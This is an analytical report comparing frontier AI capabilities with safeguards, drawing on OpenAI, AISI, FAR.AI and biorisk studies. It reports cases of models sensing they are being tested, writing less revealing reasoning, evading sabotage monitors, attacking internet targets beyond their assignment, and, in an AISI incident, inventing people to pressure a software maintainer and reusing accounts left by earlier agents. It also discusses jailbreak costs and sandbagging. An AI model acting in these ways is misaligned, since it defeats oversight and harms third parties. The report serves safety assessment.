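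These results are less reassuring if the model detects that it is being tested. In the replayed tasks, Astra's written reasoning showed signs of this awareness 9.6 percent of the time, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found such signs in 41.1 percent of its own samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6 percent at the highest. Apollo, which had only three days for its tests, concluded that, given this awareness, low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

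The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, got a more worrying result from simulated hacking exercises. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went outside its assignment and attacked simulated targets on the internet. It still did so in 2 of 500 runs when the instructions explicitly ruled out internet access. Astra often considered that the setting might be fake and sometimes spotted mistakes in the simulation. It may attack only when it knows that nothing is real, but in earlier incidents other companies' models wrongly described real systems as simulated before attacking them.

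If a model can tell when it is being tested, both of OpenAI's reports become less reliable. The model could deliberately do badly on a capability test, which would make the estimate in the Capabilities Report too low, or behave unusually well on a safety test, which would make the Safeguards Report too favorable. Both errors make the residual risk look smaller. Having different teams write the reports would not help much, since both teams would depend on the behavior of the same model.

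The risk that deliberate underperformance will distort the Capabilities Report is so far mostly hypothetical. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform, the model could do so without alerting monitors built to catch it, but there is no sign that it held back in the cybersecurity tests, where it reached the top level. Deliberate underperformance matters more in areas where a model scores just below a threshold, because OpenAI might then never write a Safeguards Report.

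The Safeguards Report faces a more immediate danger. When OpenAI rechecked the replayed tasks in which neither model mentioned being tested, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags. This check is useful, but it can only rule out awareness of testing that a model writes down. OpenAI also found that Astra's reasoning had become shorter and less likely to include incriminating information. Since the monitor judged misbehavior from that reasoning, some of the fall in flags could have occurred because Astra revealed less.

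Astra can also follow instructions about how to write its reasoning. In passages of about 1,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), it did so 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 16.1 percent for Sol. In one example, it filled its reasoning with a description of a sunlit desk, as instructed, and still answered an unrelated history question correctly. When OpenAI asked it to carry out hidden sabotage, it sometimes avoided triggering the top-priority alert that summons the security team. But monitors that had access to the model's actions as well as its reasoning, and were tuned to catch as much as possible, missed almost nothing. OpenAI also found no evidence that Astra could hide complicated reasoning inside innocent-looking text.

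Between Sol and Astra, capabilities rose and refusals improved, but one important form of monitoring got worse. OpenAI disclosed this prominently in its *Safety overview* (2026) and released the model anyway, mainly because Astra had done better in alignment tests, which evaluation awareness makes harder to trust. The company has since promised not to accept further losses in monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to demonstrate alignment, but the system card does not give the limit.

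### Limiting capability first

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), the limits would change over time, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. The proposal would reverse the order OpenAI followed with Astra, when it discovered the capability first and then hurried to strengthen the safeguards.

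Such a limit needs a number. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens in the text and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the actual token at position i. If a model gives the correct tokens in a two-token text probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, as though it were choosing each time among four equally likely options. Lower perplexity means better prediction. The measure takes little compute to calculate and doesn't depend on exam questions that models will soon master.

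Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A company could, for example, make a model slightly worse at predicting the chosen texts without making it any worse at hacking. Perplexity also measures only capabilities, so companies would still have to agree on what makes safeguards adequate.

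Kaplan's other objection is that the perplexity limit would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at tasks without making it better at predicting text. This shift might also make models harder to monitor, because OpenAI found that Astra's control over its written reasoning grew especially during reinforcement learning.

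## How hard safeguards are to break: the UK AI Security Institute and FAR.AI

Perplexity would measure what models can do, but there is no agreed measure of safeguard strength to compare it with. OpenAI compared Astra's jailbreak results only with those of its own earlier model, on a test it designed itself. Outside testers have tried three measures that could apply to any company's model: the hours an expert needs to find a jailbreak, the money an attacker would have to spend, and the share of attempts that succeed.

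### Hours, dollars and attempts

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how many hours its experts, posing as attackers, need to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on a wide range of harmful requests. Expert hours are a sensible unit because most would-be attackers lack skill. But the count depends on who is attacking. A team that broke last year's model brings its experience to this year's, so an unchanged safeguard can look weaker each time the team returns. Automation also makes expert hours a less useful measure. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, and an attacker with such a tool needs computer time more than expertise.

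FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, estimates how many dollars an attacker would spend to find one universal jailbreak with FAR.AI's own automated toolkit. Readers can use this estimate to compare different companies' models directly, but it leaves out the cost of building the toolkit and the risk of getting caught. FAR.AI cautions in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that its figures measure how hard an attack is to find and are not prices anyone would pay on a market.

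Gray Swan, which runs public jailbreaking contests, ranks 54 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* by the chance that a single attempt gets help with chemical or biological weapons. Among the models it added in November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra helped in 1.4 percent of attempts on chemical weapons and 2.9 percent on biological ones. The rates for Google's Gemini 4 Neon were 5.7 and 6.2 percent.

A low rate per attempt can still mean a high chance of success for someone who keeps trying. If every attempt has the same independent chance p of working, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

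1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The chance of at least one success in fifty attempts is about 50 percent if each attempt has a 1.4 percent chance of succeeding, and about 95 percent if each has a 5.7 percent chance.

Real attempts are not independent, though. In a Gray Swan contest in late November, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models, an average of more than 1,200 each, and 2.8 percent of the messages broke through. Only 1,179 contestants, about one in four, ever succeeded. Skill and persistence evidently vary widely, so the average success rate understates the risk from the people a developer should worry about most. Outside a contest, a company can also ban an account after a few suspicious messages, so an attacker may never get fifty attempts.

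None of the three units measures how long a jailbreak keeps working. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, write that developers can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell them. A safeguard that is broken in an hour but fixed the same day may protect people better than one that takes a week to break and then stays broken for months.

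### What the institute's trends show

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* is the main public source that follows both capabilities and safeguards over time. The only edition so far was published on 18 December 2025, according to the British government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). It draws on two years of AISI research on more than 30 systems and covers models released up to October 2025.

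| What AISI measured | Earlier result | Later result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of hacking task that models complete half the time, in human expert time | Under 10 minutes, early 2023 | Over an hour, mid-2025 | Best model at each date, normally 10 runs per task |
| Success on apprentice-level hacking tasks | Under 9 percent, late 2023 | About 50 percent, 2025 | Same |
| Success on software tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5 percent, late 2023 | Over 40 percent, mid-2025 | Same |
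| Score on biology questions, compared with experts holding PhDs | About 40 percent lower, 2022 | About 60 percent higher, 2025 | More than 280 questions |
| Expert time to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours, for a model released six months later | Two unnamed models from 2024–2025 |

The time needed for a jailbreak rose about fortyfold in six months. The length of hacking tasks doubled roughly every eight months, so it would have grown by a factor of 1.7 in the same period. This difference is not enough to conclude that safeguards are easily outpacing capabilities.

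That conclusion would be wrong, mainly because the safeguard trend is based on two models. AISI does not say whether they came from the same developer. The starting point was also very low, since the ten-minute attack used a publicly known weakness. And biological misuse is one of the areas companies defend most heavily. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies (2025) said that breaking safeguards took about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Models with downloadable weights were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. AISI says that progress can look rapid or very muted depending on which systems and kinds of misuse are measured.

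Its testers also found a universal jailbreak in every system they examined. The most resistant one took an expert most of a working day to break.

The report has much better evidence that safeguards don't automatically improve as capabilities do. AISI compared models' scores on a standard science test with their resistance to jailbreaks from a public competition. The correlation was very weak (R² = 0.097), so differences in capability accounted for less than 10 percent of the differences in robustness. AISI's explanation is that safeguards get stronger when companies put effort into them. Developers therefore can't rely on capability gains to strengthen safeguards, and assessors can't infer the state of safeguards from a capability score.

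The capability figures are out of date. In May 2026 AISI reported that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every few months, and that the doubling had sped up. Its list of publications through late October includes no similar update on the hours needed to break safeguards.

### FAR.AI's prices

FAR.AI had compared capabilities and safeguards once before. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argued in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* that companies should publish test results from both before and after adding safeguards, since most reported only one or the other. They had no access to models without safeguards, so they instead gave four public models chemistry questions mild enough not to trigger refusals, then rewrote the questions as requests that someone making a weapon might send.

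OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o each answered 70 to 75 percent of the questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15 percent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored lower on the questions and also rarely complied. Bowen and colleagues set warning thresholds at 60 percent accuracy and 20 percent compliance, which they called arbitrary, and only GPT-4o exceeded both. These models are long out of date, but a capability test alone would have shown little difference between o1 and GPT-4o.

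*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, July 2026) left out the knowledge test and attacked the safeguards much harder. It tested the flagship models of four companies on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Software assembled 1,000 of the 1,500 attacks at random, and one experienced tester designed the other 500.

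Running every attack on every request would have taken too many resources, so the team first tested attacks on eight requests per area and kept only those that worked on at least half. It then tested these on 24 new requests, applied the same threshold, and tested the remaining attacks on all 72. An attack counted as universal if it worked on at least 75 percent of the requests in an area.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-designed attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
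|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

For cyberattacks alone, breaking Grok 4.5's safeguards cost less, at $24. These figures may still be too high for the two weaker models, because they assume that the attacker searches at random. More than three-quarters of the expert's attacks on Grok worked, compared with about 6 percent of the random ones.

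Unlike the $58, the $14,000 is a lower bound. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in Fable 5 or Sol, so it could only calculate the least an attacker would probably have to spend to find one, if one exists. This bound depends on how long the testers look. With no successes in 1,000 random attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3 percent, by a common statistical rule of thumb. If FAR.AI had run 10,000 attacks and still found nothing, the bound would have risen about tenfold without any change in the models.

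For the same reason, the leaderboard can't show whether the best safeguards are improving. It also lists no universal jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the previous models from the same two companies. The leaderboard is more informative about models with weaker safeguards. Between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5, the number of expert-designed biological jailbreaks fell from ten to none, but the number in each of the other four areas stayed the same or rose.

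Fable 5 and Sol withstood FAR.AI's attacks, but these were all fixed. FAR.AI deliberately left out the often more powerful methods that adjust to a model's responses. AISI's experts have hours to adapt their attacks, which helps explain why AISI can break every system it examines while FAR.AI found no way to break the two best.

The automated grading also made errors. People checked 600 of its verdicts and agreed with 89 percent. The software wrongly flagged 2.3 percent of failed attacks as successes, but missed 23.6 percent of real jailbreaks. At that rate, an attack that truly worked on 90 percent of requests would appear to work on about 69 percent, below the 75 percent threshold. The counts for Grok and Gemini are therefore probably too low. The counts of zero are more believable, because a human check of 200 responses from earlier Claude and GPT models found at most five successes.

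FAR.AI also did not test whether the jailbroken answers were accurate or how much they would help an attacker. Estimating expected harm from a break rate requires more assumptions about who would attempt a jailbreak and what they could do with the answer.

Along with the leaderboard, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. It requires models to resist known and easily found attacks, using defenses that rival companies already use. A model that fails is less secure than it could be with reasonable effort, but passing is only weak evidence that a model is secure. FAR.AI plans to revise the standard as attacks improve, which is sensible, but a pass in 2027 will mean something different from a pass in 2026. To measure a trend, testers would also have to run the old attacks, though developers will have had time to train against them.

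### Shopping for the weakest model

If $58 is enough to break Grok 4.5, it is fair to ask what the far stronger protection on Fable 5 achieves. FAR.AI argues that an attacker whom one model refuses will try others, so everyone's security depends heavily on the weakest models within reach. One can write the argument as a price:

price of a harmful ability = lowest cost of breaking any available model that has the ability

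The argument is strongest for abilities that many models share. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, found that low-skill attackers got past the safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 98 to 100 percent of tests. Anyone can download this model's weights, and its developer can't fix the downloaded copies. For any harmful task that DeepSeek-V4-Pro can do well, better filters at Anthropic or OpenAI barely make it harder for attackers to get help.

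Models without safeguards are much less useful to attackers who need abilities that only the most advanced models have, so how hard it is to misuse those abilities depends on the companies with the strongest safeguards. AISI found that recent open-weight models perform about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Strong safeguards on a leading model can therefore give defenders several months before the same ability is easy to get elsewhere. AISI calls this delay an "adaptation buffer", and its value depends on how defenders use it.

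The attacker may also have no choice of model. Someone who wants to turn a bank's AI assistant against the bank has to break the model the bank uses. Trying several models is risky too, because each refused request gives a company another chance to notice the attacker.

A company could use the weakest-model argument as an excuse, saying that its own safeguards make no difference because a rival's are worse. OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies both leave some room for this reasoning. The price formula suggests that the excuse is valid only if the rival's model can do the same harmful tasks, which a company launching the most capable model on the market will seldom be able to show.

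### Monitoring is losing ground

Jailbreak tests mostly concern people who misuse a model. Monitoring also has to catch a model that misbehaves on its own, and AISI has become more pessimistic about this. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026), from AISI, says that rapid capability progress has outpaced several practices for managing risk and overseeing models. Like a net assessment, this compares two things that are both changing, but AISI did not measure them on a common scale.

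On 2 December, the institute added evidence from its tests of unreleased models. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), AISI warns that several properties that monitoring depends on are weakening. The accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), reports that some are weakening faster than the team expected when it began tracking them in May.

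The warning is serious because even a better monitor may catch less when models, like Astra, reveal less in their reasoning. Monitoring is also harder to quantify than jailbreak resistance. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended, and says that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

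### A failure in the institute's own tests

In July 2026 the institute's own safeguards fell behind the models it was testing. To measure the models' maximum capabilities, its staff had given AI agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cybersecurity classifiers. Some of the agents then acted against real people and organizations.

AISI's *Incident Report*, released in August, covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 actions outside the task. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several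 cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

The barrier between the agents and AISI's other systems held, but nobody was watching the tests as they ran. The unsanctioned behavior began on 25 July, and general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July. Staff shut everything down within an hour of the alert. By then, some agents had found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left for them.

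AISI wrote that it had considered open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier generations of models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. The models had become too capable for its safeguards, even though the safeguards were no weaker than before. Regularly comparing the two might have revealed this before the July tests.

AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026) reports that the institute had tightened control of internet access, begun monitoring tests in real time and changed how it designs them. It could then resume most of its evaluations. The pause overlapped with OpenAI's decision to classify Astra as Critical and release it, although AISI tested Astra in simulations. Weak safeguards at a testing body can thus reduce what anyone learns about capabilities.

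AISI also said it intended to have METR review the incident, which would be a useful check on AISI's account of it. Other testers have had similar trouble since. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October 2026 in which agents in another organization's safety evaluation probed Epoch's site and impersonated its staff, but did not get any private data.

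### Days instead of weeks

Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported in July 2026 that some outside testers had only days to examine a new model before release, where they used to have weeks. Testers often share one connection with a cap on use, so they can reach the cap before they finish testing. Harder tests use more computing power, and some need expensive materials. The head of one testing company said that a realistic hacking test would require buying unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments.

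Short deadlines limit measures such as expert hours. Testers who have three days with a model can't find out whether its safeguards would hold for three weeks. If the safeguards hold for those three days, the testers can report only a lower bound, as FAR.AI did for Fable 5.

The institute's access to models is also insecure. It has no legal power to make companies share them (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). In September, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the institute would not get to test the two companies' new models. Weeks later, The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) relayed a report that the US government had dropped its request that the companies withhold them. A trend line is hard to interpret when models are missing, particularly the most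 capable ones. FAR.AI avoids this problem by testing models already on sale, but by then the companies have decided to release them.

### One scale for both trends

AISI's figures for hacking ability and for jailbreaks are both in hours of expert work, so it is tempting to compare them directly. Suppose a jailbreak takes h hours to find, each task the model then completes saves the attacker t hours, and the attacker completes n tasks before the developer fixes the weakness. The attacker comes out ahead when:

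n × t > h

If a jailbreak takes seven hours to find and each task saves the attacker one hour, the attacker recovers the time spent after seven tasks. If the model can do eight-hour tasks, the first one saves more time than the jailbreak took. Safeguards keep pace in this sense if the time needed to find a jailbreak (h) grows at least as fast as the number of tasks it is used for (n) times their length (t). When task length doubles, developers can compensate by making jailbreaks take twice as long to find, or by fixing them in half the time.

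This scale is too simple for a release decision. A novice who could never have done the task alone gains more than saved hours. Once someone posts a jailbreak online, h falls to almost nothing for everyone else. An hour of help with a biological weapon is far more dangerous than an hour of help with a phishing email.

Both quantities also depend on the testers' budgets. AISI found that letting agents use more computing power raises their measured ability and changes how fast the frontier appears to move. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reported a call for new benchmarks that measure the effort or cost of an attack as well as whether it succeeds. Such benchmarks would make capability results easier to compare with the cost of a jailbreak. The tests also need to be hard enough to measure the strongest models. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its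 First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra have already beaten AISI's hardest simulated network.

A claim that safeguards "keep pace" should therefore specify an ability, a type of attacker and a set of models. A company may be able to show that its newest model is harder to break than its last one, relative to what each can do. The claim is more difficult to defend for all models together, because last year's abilities become easier to obtain whenever a poorly protected model catches up. For society, it is more useful to ask whether the adaptation buffer gives defenders enough time to prepare. AISI measured the lag of open-weight models in hacking at six to ten months through most of 2025 and at four to seven months in 2026. Unless defenders have become faster by a similar amount, they are worse off than before, even if the best-protected models are much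 harder to break.

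## Biological misuse: estimating risk with and without safeguards

To estimate harm, an assessor has to combine the strength of a safeguard with the result of a capability test and with guesses about how many people will attempt an attack and how much damage they could do. Several groups have tried this for biological weapons, where one successful attack could kill a very large number of people and there are hardly any past attacks to learn from.

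The basic formula has three terms:

residual risk = attempts × chance of success × harm per success

Attempts are the number of people or groups who try to carry out an attack in a year. Their chance of success depends on which model they use and on the safeguards, monitoring and institutional defenses in their way. Harm is the average damage from a successful attack, usually counted in deaths. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the same three quantities to compare AI companies' capability thresholds. Because some attacks would happen without AI, it calculates the product once with AI and once without. The difference is the risk that AI adds.

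The share of harmful requests a filter blocks is a poor guide to this risk, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 100 people a year attempt a biological attack and that each success kills 100,000 people. Each attacker has a 0.01 percent chance of succeeding without AI and a 0.1 percent chance with a model's full help. The developer adds a filter that blocks 99 percent of harmful requests. Eighty of the attackers give up on the model after a few refusals and carry on without it. The other 20 keep trying until they find a jailbreak, and then get the model's full help.

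| Situation (invented numbers) | Calculation | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 100 × 0.01% × 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Model without safeguards | 100 × 0.1% × 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Model with the filter | (80 × 0.01% + 20 × 0.1%) × 100,000 | 2,800 |

Expected deaths are an average over many years. With the filter in place, most years would have no deaths, and an attack would succeed about once every 36 years.

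The model adds 9,000 expected deaths a year without the filter and 1,800 with it, so the filter removes 80 percent of the added risk. An assessor who multiplied 9,000 by the 1 percent of requests that get through would report 90 deaths, a twentieth of the correct figure.

The filter reduces risk even less if the most persistent people are also the most able. Suppose the twenty have a 0.3 percent chance with the model's full help and the other eighty have a 0.05 percent chance, which leaves the average at 0.1 percent. Expected deaths with the filter rise to 6,800, and the filter removes only a little over a third of the added risk, though it still blocks 99 percent of requests.

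### What experts forecast

Real values for these terms are hard to find, so researchers have asked people to estimate the result directly. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) for *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. The Forecasting Research Institute, which organized the study, reports in its summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, that 78 percent of the experts had doctorates and 59 percent had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

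Participants estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then estimated it again for each of thirteen AI abilities, assuming AI had shown that ability in early 2026.

The median expert put the annual risk at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. These rates correspond to one such epidemic about every 330 years and every 67 years, respectively. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

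The institute also asked how much protections would help, but in a different scenario, where AI had enabled half of non-experts to make a living influenza virus. The median expert put the annual risk there at 1.25 percent, falling to 0.4 percent if the most advanced models were closed and protected against jailbreaks, and if major economies required companies that make DNA to order to screen their customers and orders. In this scenario, the protections would remove about 90 percent of the risk that AI had added. The institute did not ask how much they would lower the 1.5 percent estimate from the earlier scenario.

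### Screening DNA orders

An AI company can take only some of the measures that the 0.4 percent figure assumes. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* covers five practices, from filtering training data to testing before release, all of which apply to the developer's own models. They do nothing about an attacker who uses another company's model or no model at all.

DNA-synthesis screening can stop such an attacker. Companies that make DNA to order check whether the requested sequence is dangerous and whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. In the invented example, screening that halved everyone's chance of success would cut expected deaths from 2,800 to 1,400. That reduction includes half of the original 1,000 expected deaths, which had nothing to do with AI.

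Righetti (2025) notes in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* that many of these companies try to detect suspicious orders, but some do not screen at all. The Belfer Center, a research center at Harvard, recommends universal screening, customer verification, and mandatory reports of customers who fail a check. Uneven screening has the same flaw as uneven jailbreak protection, since an attacker can look for the weakest supplier. A developer that counts on screening in its risk estimate therefore needs to know how many suppliers screen and how well, which its own tests cannot show.

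### After the models passed the test

Most of the experts thought AI would reach the abilities in the survey between 2030 and 2040. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, found that OpenAI's o3 already matched a top team of virologists on the test in April 2025, before the study came out. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan* reports that models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic now outperform human experts on the same test. Anterola and colleagues put the highest model score in spring 2026 at about 52 percent, compared with about 22 percent for experts.

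The annual risk is not necessarily 1.5 percent now. Most experts thought AI was unlikely to pass the test early, so when the institute asked them to suppose it had, they may have imagined that AI had also become much more useful in the laboratory. But the test may have been easier for AI than they thought, which would make passing it weaker evidence of danger.

Later evidence supports this reading. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, a follow-up from the Forecasting Research Institute, compared forecasts with the results of a randomized laboratory trial of AI uplift. The median forecaster expected 12 percent of the internet-only group to succeed at three core tasks, but 7 percent did. Forecasts for the group with AI were further off, at 27 percent when 5 percent succeeded. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of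 the risk of a large outbreak in 2028.

Forecasters therefore underestimated AI's performance on a written test and overestimated it in the laboratory. The superforecasters predicted the trial better than the specialists in biosecurity and virology did, so subject knowledge does not guarantee good forecasts. However, the trial tested models from mid-2025, and those now on sale are far more capable. The institute does not appear to have repeated its full survey for these newer models.

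### What an uplift trial can measure

Trials like this one supply evidence for the middle term of the formula, the chance of success. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, define a model's uplift as a ratio:

uplift = performance of people with AI ÷ performance of people without it

A ratio of 1 between the success rates with and without AI means the model made no difference. The researchers recommend also testing AI working alone, to see whether people contribute anything or merely pass on the model's answers. If nobody succeeds without AI but somebody does with it, the ratio is infinite, which the researchers treat as a warning that the model has made a new kind of attacker possible.

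Small trials give unreliable estimates of the ratio between the aided and unaided groups' success rates. If each group has 75 people and 7 percent of the unaided group succeed, or about five people, two or three chance successes in the aided group would raise the ratio by about half. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore want trials large enough to have a 95 percent chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety. They also warn against reading "no significant difference" as proof of safety, because a small trial can easily miss a real effect. To claim that a model is safe, researchers should show that its effect lies within limits they set beforehand.

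In Anthropic's trials with experts, participants using Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those without it. For Opus 4.5 the ratio was 1.97, just under the warning level of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance. Testers then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. Anterola and colleagues point out that the samples were small and the results came without confidence intervals, so both the rise and the reversal could be noise. Opus 4.6 might also have detected the test and given less help than it could.

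Even an exact ratio would not fit directly into the formula. For ethical reasons, participants work on harmless substitutes, and doubling someone's score on a written plan does not double their chance of carrying it out. A project with several steps succeeds only if every step does. If the chances for three steps are 50, 50 and 1 percent, the chance for the whole project is 0.25 percent. Help that made the first two steps certain would raise this to 1 percent, and it could rise further only if the third step became easier.

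Anterola and colleagues think this describes biology fairly well at present, since models help a great deal with information but much less with physical work and practical skill. They do not expect this to last, because AI is starting to guide and automate laboratory work too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that substantial uncertainty remains about how much AI raises the overall biological and chemical risk.

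### From a trial result to an annual risk

Righetti tried to link trial results to harm with a model that has six parameters: the number of people with a given level of training, the share who could do the laboratory work, the share who would be caught or otherwise stopped, the share who would want to try, the chance that an attack starts an epidemic, and the number of deaths if it does. The model covers only individuals and groups of up to five people and leaves out any new safeguards on the AI.

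Righetti then supposed that a trial had found that AI enabled an extra 10 percent of science graduates to complete a difficult laboratory task and helped them write attack plans that a panel of judges considered satisfactory. Under those assumptions, the annual chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15 percent to about 1 percent, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The number of people able to make a virus grows elevenfold but the risk grows only sevenfold, because Righetti assumes that most of the people who gain this ability are less likely than trained biologists to try.

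The 1 percent figure could be anything from 0.15 to 13 percent, and the estimate of 14,000 deaths anything from 1,200 to 305,000. Uncertainty grows with each multiplication. When eleven reviewers made their own estimates, the number of capable people typically spanned one order of magnitude, the chance of an epidemic two, and expected deaths three.

The model also shows that the terms of the formula are not independent. If AI raises only the laboratory success rate of science graduates, to 10 percent, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year. If one graduate in a million wants to attack but AI gives no extra help, expected deaths stay below 33,000. With both changes, they exceed 100,000. People may well become more willing to try something once it looks feasible, so a capable AI model could increase attempts as well as the chance of success. A laboratory trial cannot detect an increase in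 attempts, because the organizers recruit the participants and give them the task.

The reviewers, six experts and five superforecasters, put the rise at 0.1 to 0.6 percent, close to Righetti's figures. This agreement is only mild support, because the reviewers had read Righetti's draft before they answered. Righetti also co-authored the institute's survey, so the two studies are not fully independent. Righetti's estimate covered only epidemics that were caused by small groups and killed more than 10,000 people, whereas the survey covered any human-caused epidemic that killed more than 100,000.

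### A safety case that responds to jailbreaks

None of these estimates uses the results of a jailbreak test. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could include them. In the paper, a hypothetical developer wants to argue that the expected harm from a model that would be dangerous without safeguards stays below a chosen threshold.

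Specialists in the threat first write a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need. A red team, people hired to act as attackers, then tries to get the model to answer them, and the developer records how many requests each person gets answered in a given time. When a tester's suspicious behavior would have led to a ban, the developer tells them but leaves the account open so the test can continue. The developer then adds the time a real attacker would need to get a new account, which a separate team measures.

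The developer puts these times into what Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model. Experts estimate how many people make an attempt each year, how long they are willing to spend, and how their chance of success grows with time if they have no AI. Capability evaluations show how much faster it would grow with an unprotected model. Safeguards then delay the attacker:

chance with safeguards after (r ÷ Q + E) days = chance without safeguards after r ÷ Q days

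Here r is the number of requests the attacker has had answered, Q is the number an unprotected model would answer per day, and E is the extra time needed to get past the safeguards for those r requests. The safeguards delay the attacker's progress but don't otherwise change it. Suppose someone needs 40 days with an unprotected model to reach a 1 percent chance of success, and safeguards add 30 days. Reaching that chance now takes 70 days, so a person willing to spend only 60 gives up before then, while one willing to spend 100 still gets there. To get the yearly risk, the developer averages the chance of success over how long different attackers are willing to spend, then multiplies it by the number of attempts per year and the damage a successful attack would cause. Subtracting the risk that would exist without the model gives the risk the model adds.

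This method accounts for persistent attackers much better than the percentage of blocked requests does. After release, the red team keeps searching for new jailbreaks for months, including on the internet and black markets, and the developer recalculates the risk as they appear. If the estimate is on course to exceed the threshold, the developer has one month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access.

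Clymer and colleagues chose the month arbitrarily but tested it in a simulation where a jailbreak suddenly made all the safeguards useless. With their example numbers, risk took three months to cross the threshold, because attackers still needed time to do the work. A month would be far too long if someone could do the harm in a few days, a problem they leave open.

They call this a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters", and some of its assumptions look weak. It fixes the number of attempts per year, but Righetti's results suggest that changing this number could matter greatly. It also assumes that safeguards stay in place, since outsiders are unlikely to be able to remove them. But safeguards can also fail from inside, as they did at Anthropic, where the biological filters missed contractors' conversations for eleven months.

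Separate teams could measure capabilities and safeguards here, and the list of requests would connect their work. If the threat specialists leave out a route to harm, the red team will not try it, and a good result will not show whether the safeguards block it. The safety case also requires that the red team have no other stake in the result, such as shares in the company. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, recommends separating the red team from the people who build the protections, so that they do not share blind spots.

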